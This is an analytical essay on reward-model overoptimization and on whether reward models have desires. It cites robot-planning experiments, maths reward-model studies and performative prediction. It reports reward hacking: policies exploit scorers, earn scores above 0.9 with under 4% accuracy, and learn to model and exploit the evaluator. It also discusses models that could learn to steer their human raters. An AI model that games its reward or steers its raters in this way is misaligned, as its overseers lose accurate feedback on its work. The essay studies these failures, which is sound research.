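Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect of this pressure on simulated robots. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They fitted a small network, the scorer, to choices between pairs of clips, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model. Each robot began with a cloned policy that imitated recorded behaviour. At every step, a planner made 256 random variations on the cloned policy's next 20 moves and weighted each in proportion to exp(score/λ). The robot then carried out the first move of the weighted average. As with β in policy training, a smaller λ makes the highest-scoring plans dominate more. Bakshi and Bose call the search gentle when λ is 3 and hard when it is 0.01.

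The table shows the true return, which is the total reward the simulator assigns. The perfect scorer plans with that reward.

| Task | Cloned policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
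| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the perfect scorer, hard search beat the cloned policy on every task except Hopper, where the robot often fell over beyond the planner's lookahead window. With a learned scorer, hard search did worse than the cloned policy on every task in the table. The largest drop was 76%, on the drawer task with human labels. The robot opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs there, while the cloned policy had opened it in 10 out of 10. Yet the learned scorers agreed with 75% to 97% of the labels that Bakshi and Bose had held back from training, and the 97% came from the scorer with human drawer labels.

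One of the two authors had labelled those 300 pairs, and could not tell the clips apart in 55 of them. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they ranked only the other 245 pairs correctly, it never opened it. The planner chooses between plans that are nearly as good as each other, so it depends on the close comparisons that the labeller could not make. In a recorded run, the robot's arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

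Hard search against a learned scorer can also help, as it did in a window-opening task. These experiments used small networks in simulated worlds, and only two people provided the labels.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how badly search can go wrong. The gain that the scores promise and the gain in true return can differ by at most

spread of the scorer's errors across the plans × distance moved

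The distance is 0 if the planner weights all 256 plans equally, 1 if it spreads its weight evenly over half of them, and about 16 if it uses only one. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the true gain can fall short of the predicted gain by at most 0.1 when the planner uses the top-scoring half of the plans, but by up to 1.6 when it uses only the top-scoring plan. An error that is the same for every plan has a standard deviation of 0, so it causes no shortfall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that, for rewards in general, a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly.

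### Overoptimization in language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described the pattern for language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters so they could measure quality throughout. As a policy drifted from its starting point, its gold score first rose with the square root of the drift and later fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The improvement that a policy can achieve grows roughly with

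√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the permitted drift and M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. A developer who lets the policy drift much further than log M therefore gains little and risks overoptimization.

Checks on old data give little warning of how a judge will fail on new writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes judges trained on preferences between human-written stories, and cautions that agreement with those preferences doesn't establish that a judge will be reliable on what a policy writes later. Where a judge goes wrong also matters, not just how often, because some pairs of answers affect the policy's training more than others.

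The gap between score and quality can become very large. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition mathematics problems, using reward models that evaluate each step of a solution. The policies' scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while their accuracy stayed below 4%, and stylistic shortcuts accounted for about 43% of the rise in score. These reward models judge mathematical reasoning rather than predict raters' choices, but developers use them as training targets just as they use models that predict preferences.

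### A forecast adopted as a quota

Someone who thinks that a desire is a functional role has good reason to say that optimization pressure can create one. On that view, a state is a desire because of what it does, and what it does can change when only its surroundings change. In a similar way, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby, though nothing in him changes. Before policy training begins, a high score for naming Ramaphosa has no effect. Once developers connect the reward model to a policy, the score makes answers that name him more common, and it would do so with many different starting policies. If desires are states that bring things about in this way, the score has become a desire without any change to the reward model's weights.

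Now suppose that Priya, an analyst, forecasts that a shop will sell 500 umbrellas in October. Her manager likes the figure, makes it the sales team's quota and pays a bonus for reaching it. The staff move the umbrellas next to the door and start calling old customers. Much of their work is now aimed at selling 500 umbrellas, but Priya doesn't want umbrellas sold any more than she did before, and she may not even know about the quota. If the staff reach 500 by selling umbrellas to relatives who return them in November, they make her forecast look right without giving her anything she wanted.

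A defender of the desire reading could object that Priya has many real desires to compare with her forecast, whereas a reward model has only its scores. But if we replaced her with a spreadsheet that extrapolates from last year's sales, the quota would work just as well, and we would be even less inclined to say that the spreadsheet wanted to sell umbrellas.

The defender does better to point out that somebody has 500 sales as a goal, namely the shop. This brings out the two premises on which the dispute depends. One is that a state's role includes what other systems do with it. The other is that a desire belongs to the system that contains the state, and not to the system whose behaviour the state guides. To show that the reward model itself acquires a desire, the defender needs both. Someone who rejects the premise about roles will say that the reward model's part is over once it has produced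 a score. Someone who accepts that premise but rejects the one about ownership can say that the shop wants 500 sales, and that the combined training system wants answers that name Ramaphosa, without attributing a desire to Priya or to the reward model. (The reward theories of desire point the same way, since they require the learning signal to arise within the one who has the desire.)

The premise about roles also conflicts with the idea that identical copies of a reward model should have the same desires. A copy used to train a policy would have desires that a copy used only to study raters lacked. Many philosophers accept that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings. The premise makes the stronger claim that surroundings determine whether the thinker has a desire at all.

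### Use as a target

If developers only use the reward model as a target, the policy and its answers change but the reward model does not. On Millikan's account, its scores may still acquire the function of steering, but that wouldn't show that the reward model wants anything, because a sales quota has the same function without having desires.

Ward's requirement that a directive state can reach the same outcome by different routes is harder to apply. Bakshi and Bose's planner compares 256 plans at every step and chooses again after every move, so something in the system does pursue high scores by varied means, but all the variation comes from the planner. With the same human-label scorer, the robot opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs under gentle search and 0 of 20 under hard search. If the planner weighted every plan equally, the system would stop pursuing high scores, even though the scorer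 would still give each plan the same score as before.

New desires are more likely to arise in the policy, because training does change it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy can learn to model the evaluator as separate from the task and to exploit it. Such a policy might want high scores, but that wouldn't mean the reward model wanted anything.

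### Choosing or retraining a reward model for its effects

Developers can also choose a reward model for its effect on policies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that some researchers want to judge reward models by whether they produce better policies, not only by how well they predict choices.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these standards can conflict. A policy learns from differences between the scores of the answers it gives. If it gives A and B half the time each, and they score 1.0 and 0.4, the variance of the scores is 0.09. Another reward model could rank every answer correctly but give A 1.0 and B 0.94, with much lower scores only for answers that this policy almost never writes. The variance would then be only 0.0009. The paper proves a lower bound on the time that a given improvement takes. The bound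 is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a hundredfold drop in variance multiplies it by about 4.6.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" reports experiments in which a high-quality reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained several reward models on its preferences and constructed another that ranked every pair correctly but kept the scores close together. Policies improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones, including one that correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a less accurate model worked better than the high-quality model itself. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because the policy may start to exploit an inaccurate model's errors.

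Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models, uses each to train a small policy, and keeps the one whose policy people like best. The developer kept that reward model because of how it steers policies, so there is more reason to call steering its function than if the developer had simply put it to use. But Priya's company might likewise keep her on because her optimistic forecasts make the staff work harder, and she could still be indifferent to umbrellas.

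Choosing a reward model in this way doesn't make it adapt to the language model it trains either. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several language models, and the one that worked best varied from one language model to another. A frozen reward model gives an answer the same score whichever language model wrote it, whereas a human teacher who wanted her pupils to improve would adjust to each of them, perhaps by marking more finely where a particular pupil's answers differed.

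*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) trains an extra term that is added to the score to make the score a better training signal. The loss favours terms that separate good answers from bad ones, spread the scores out and leave the best policy unchanged. On a standard test, a policy trained with the extra term had a win rate of 90.8%, compared with 84.3% for the same method without it. But the loss doesn't measure how well a policy trained on the scores performs, so the term isn't trained on its effect on the policy.

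Retraining changes the reward model itself. Retraining on fresh labels from raters corrects a forecast. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that updates the reward model during policy training without new human labels. The method treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. It also pushes scores further apart and gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity. In one set of experiments, it raised policies' win rates by 5.2% to 8.0%.

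Raters no longer correct the scores during such updates, so the scores behave less like beliefs. The updates increase the reward model's confidence in rankings it has already made. But the scores don't become more like desires, because the updates don't reward the model for getting the policy to write one answer instead of another.

Retraining on a policy's outputs may also change what a model predicts. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a program that checks one part of a task, such as whether a mathematics answer has the required format. Developers might test it by how often it scores a complete success above a failure. Once the policy has mastered the format, nearly all its failures are wrong numbers in the right format, and even a perfect format checker can't tell those from successes. On one set of problems, a perfect checker's score on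 this test fell from 0.922 to 0.519, where 0.5 is chance. The test can then favour a checker that is worse at judging format but picks up something about the numbers. Feedback from the policy has a large effect here, but it favours better predictions of overall success, not influence over the policy.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) describes a form of retraining that fits a reward model to people's choices between clips of the policy that the reward model produces. A hypergradient accounts for how changing the reward model's weights would alter both its predictions and the policy, and therefore the clips. Unlike the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, this method could give a reward model credit for influencing the policy in ways that make later comparisons easier to predict.

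Suppose people's choices are easiest to predict when the robot falls over in one of the two clips. Training could then favour scores that lead the robot to fall over sometimes. If a designer made falling impossible, further training might lead it to freeze sometimes instead. The reward model would have learned to steer the policy towards predictable comparisons by different means. By Butlin's standard, the case for saying it has a goal would be much stronger than for an ordinary reward model. This is an inference from the form of the loss, not an experimental result.

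### Predictions that change the raters

Predictions can also change the people they are about. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such predictions for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey (2023) gives the example of a website that predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast that a road will be clear can have the opposite effect, because drivers who hear it will fill the road.

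A reward model could affect raters through the policy. Suppose it predicts what share of raters prefer bullet points to paragraphs. A higher prediction leads the policy to write more bullet points, and raters get more used to them, so the share who prefer them ends up at 30% plus half the predicted share. In the table, the error for each rater is the squared difference between the prediction and the rater's choice (1 for bullet points, 0 for paragraphs).

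| Predicted share | Share who then prefer bullet points | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

A prediction of 60% comes true after people have reacted to it. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one prediction like this exists whenever people's reaction varies continuously with the prediction. If the developers in this example kept refitting the model to raters' latest choices, its predictions would go from 20% to 40%, 50%, 55% and on towards 60%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, as this one is at 60%. If people react too strongly to the predictions, refitting may never settle.

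But 60% doesn't give the smallest error, because individual choices are hard to predict when raters split 60 to 40. A prediction of 100% does better, although only 80% of raters would then prefer bullet points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain such cases by dividing the error after deployment into two parts:

error on people as they are now + change in error caused by changing people

They call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the second "steering". If the model currently predicts 60%, its error is 0.24. A prediction of 100% has an error of 0.40 on people as they are, but their reaction to it lowers the error by 0.20, to 0.20. A method that only learns stays at 60% because 0.24 is less than 0.40, while a method that minimizes the error after deployment moves to 100% because 0.20 is less than 0.24.

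A model that developers simply refit influences raters, but steering them is not its function. Refitting doesn't select the 60% prediction for its effect on people, and if raters came to like bullet points less, the predictions would fall too. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, but the rumour has no desires, and the depositors who believe it would much rather the bank survived.

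Training a model to minimize its error after deployment is different, because its predictions then depend on how they affect raters. Steering raters would be one of the model's functions, and if bullet points stopped making raters more alike, continued training might find something else that did. If the model had a goal, it would be to have predictable raters, with bullet points only a means. We still couldn't tell from the scores what the model wanted, because it would score bullet points highly whether it was aiming at bullet points or at predictability.

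The goal might also belong to the company. *Performative Power* (2022) treats learning about users and steering them as different ways for a firm to optimize. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) proves that, in one kind of performative setting, a single predictor can supply the best decision rule for many competing objectives. A company that wanted people to like bullet points and one that wanted them to like paragraphs could both use the same predictor. So a model can predict how people will react to each decision without favouring any of the reactions.

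### A rival desire or a false forecast?

Optimizers exploit even models that nobody would credit with desires. A world model, for example, predicts what will happen after each possible action, without evaluating any of it. If it wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall, a planner may well send the robot into the wall. So when a policy earns high scores with answers that raters dislike, this doesn't by itself show that the reward model wants something different from the raters, though it is natural to describe it that way.

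*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it implies that one policy is better than another when the reverse is true. It proves that, for sufficiently large sets of policies, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the model is perfect or its errors leave the ranking of policies intact. It also shows how to convert any such case into one where the error is in a reward function instead. The reverse conversion isn't always possible, so the two failures aren't quite the same. Still, when an optimizer does well according to a model but badly in reality, that is evidence that the model is inaccurate somewhere, whether the model evaluates or only describes.

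Bakshi and Bose's results count more directly against a rival desire, because they also recorded how the scorer rated what the robot ended up doing. On the drawer with 500 synthetic labels, this rating rose sharply as true return fell. The arm had parked in a corner that the labelled clips never showed and that the scorer overrated. One could describe this as the scorer getting what it wanted. With human labels, however, the scorer's own rating fell too, so if the scorer had a desire of its own, hard search was frustrating that desire along with the labeller's. Bakshi and Bose think each plan looked good when the planner chose it but didn't hold up once the planner chose again at the next step.

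The case of the corner also looks more like a false forecast. Scorers that started from different random weights disagreed about the overrated states, and when Bakshi and Bose penalized disagreement, return under hard search rose from 504 to 801. If the scorers had all learned to want the arm in the corner, they should have agreed about it. More plausibly, each extrapolated beyond its labels in its own way. In another experiment, Bakshi and Bose kept the total at 500 labels but used half of them on clips from the planner's own episodes, which raised return to 834. This is weaker evidence, because new labels might change a desire as well as correct a forecast.

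Overoptimization may not require a false score. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, training against one reward model produced elaborate but flawed solutions, while training against another produced very short ones that avoided mistakes by leaving almost everything out. The second reward model had learned to find the first wrong step. These short solutions may have no wrong step, so their high scores were arguably accurate. The failure came from using the absence of mistakes as a substitute for a correct answer.

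The policy that wrote those short solutions might have acquired a goal of scoring well, or only a habit of brevity. We could test this by telling it that longer solutions now score higher. If it wanted high scores and understood the message, it should start writing longer ones, whereas a habit would probably persist. The result would be evidence only about the policy, because the reward model would still give the same scores to the same solutions.
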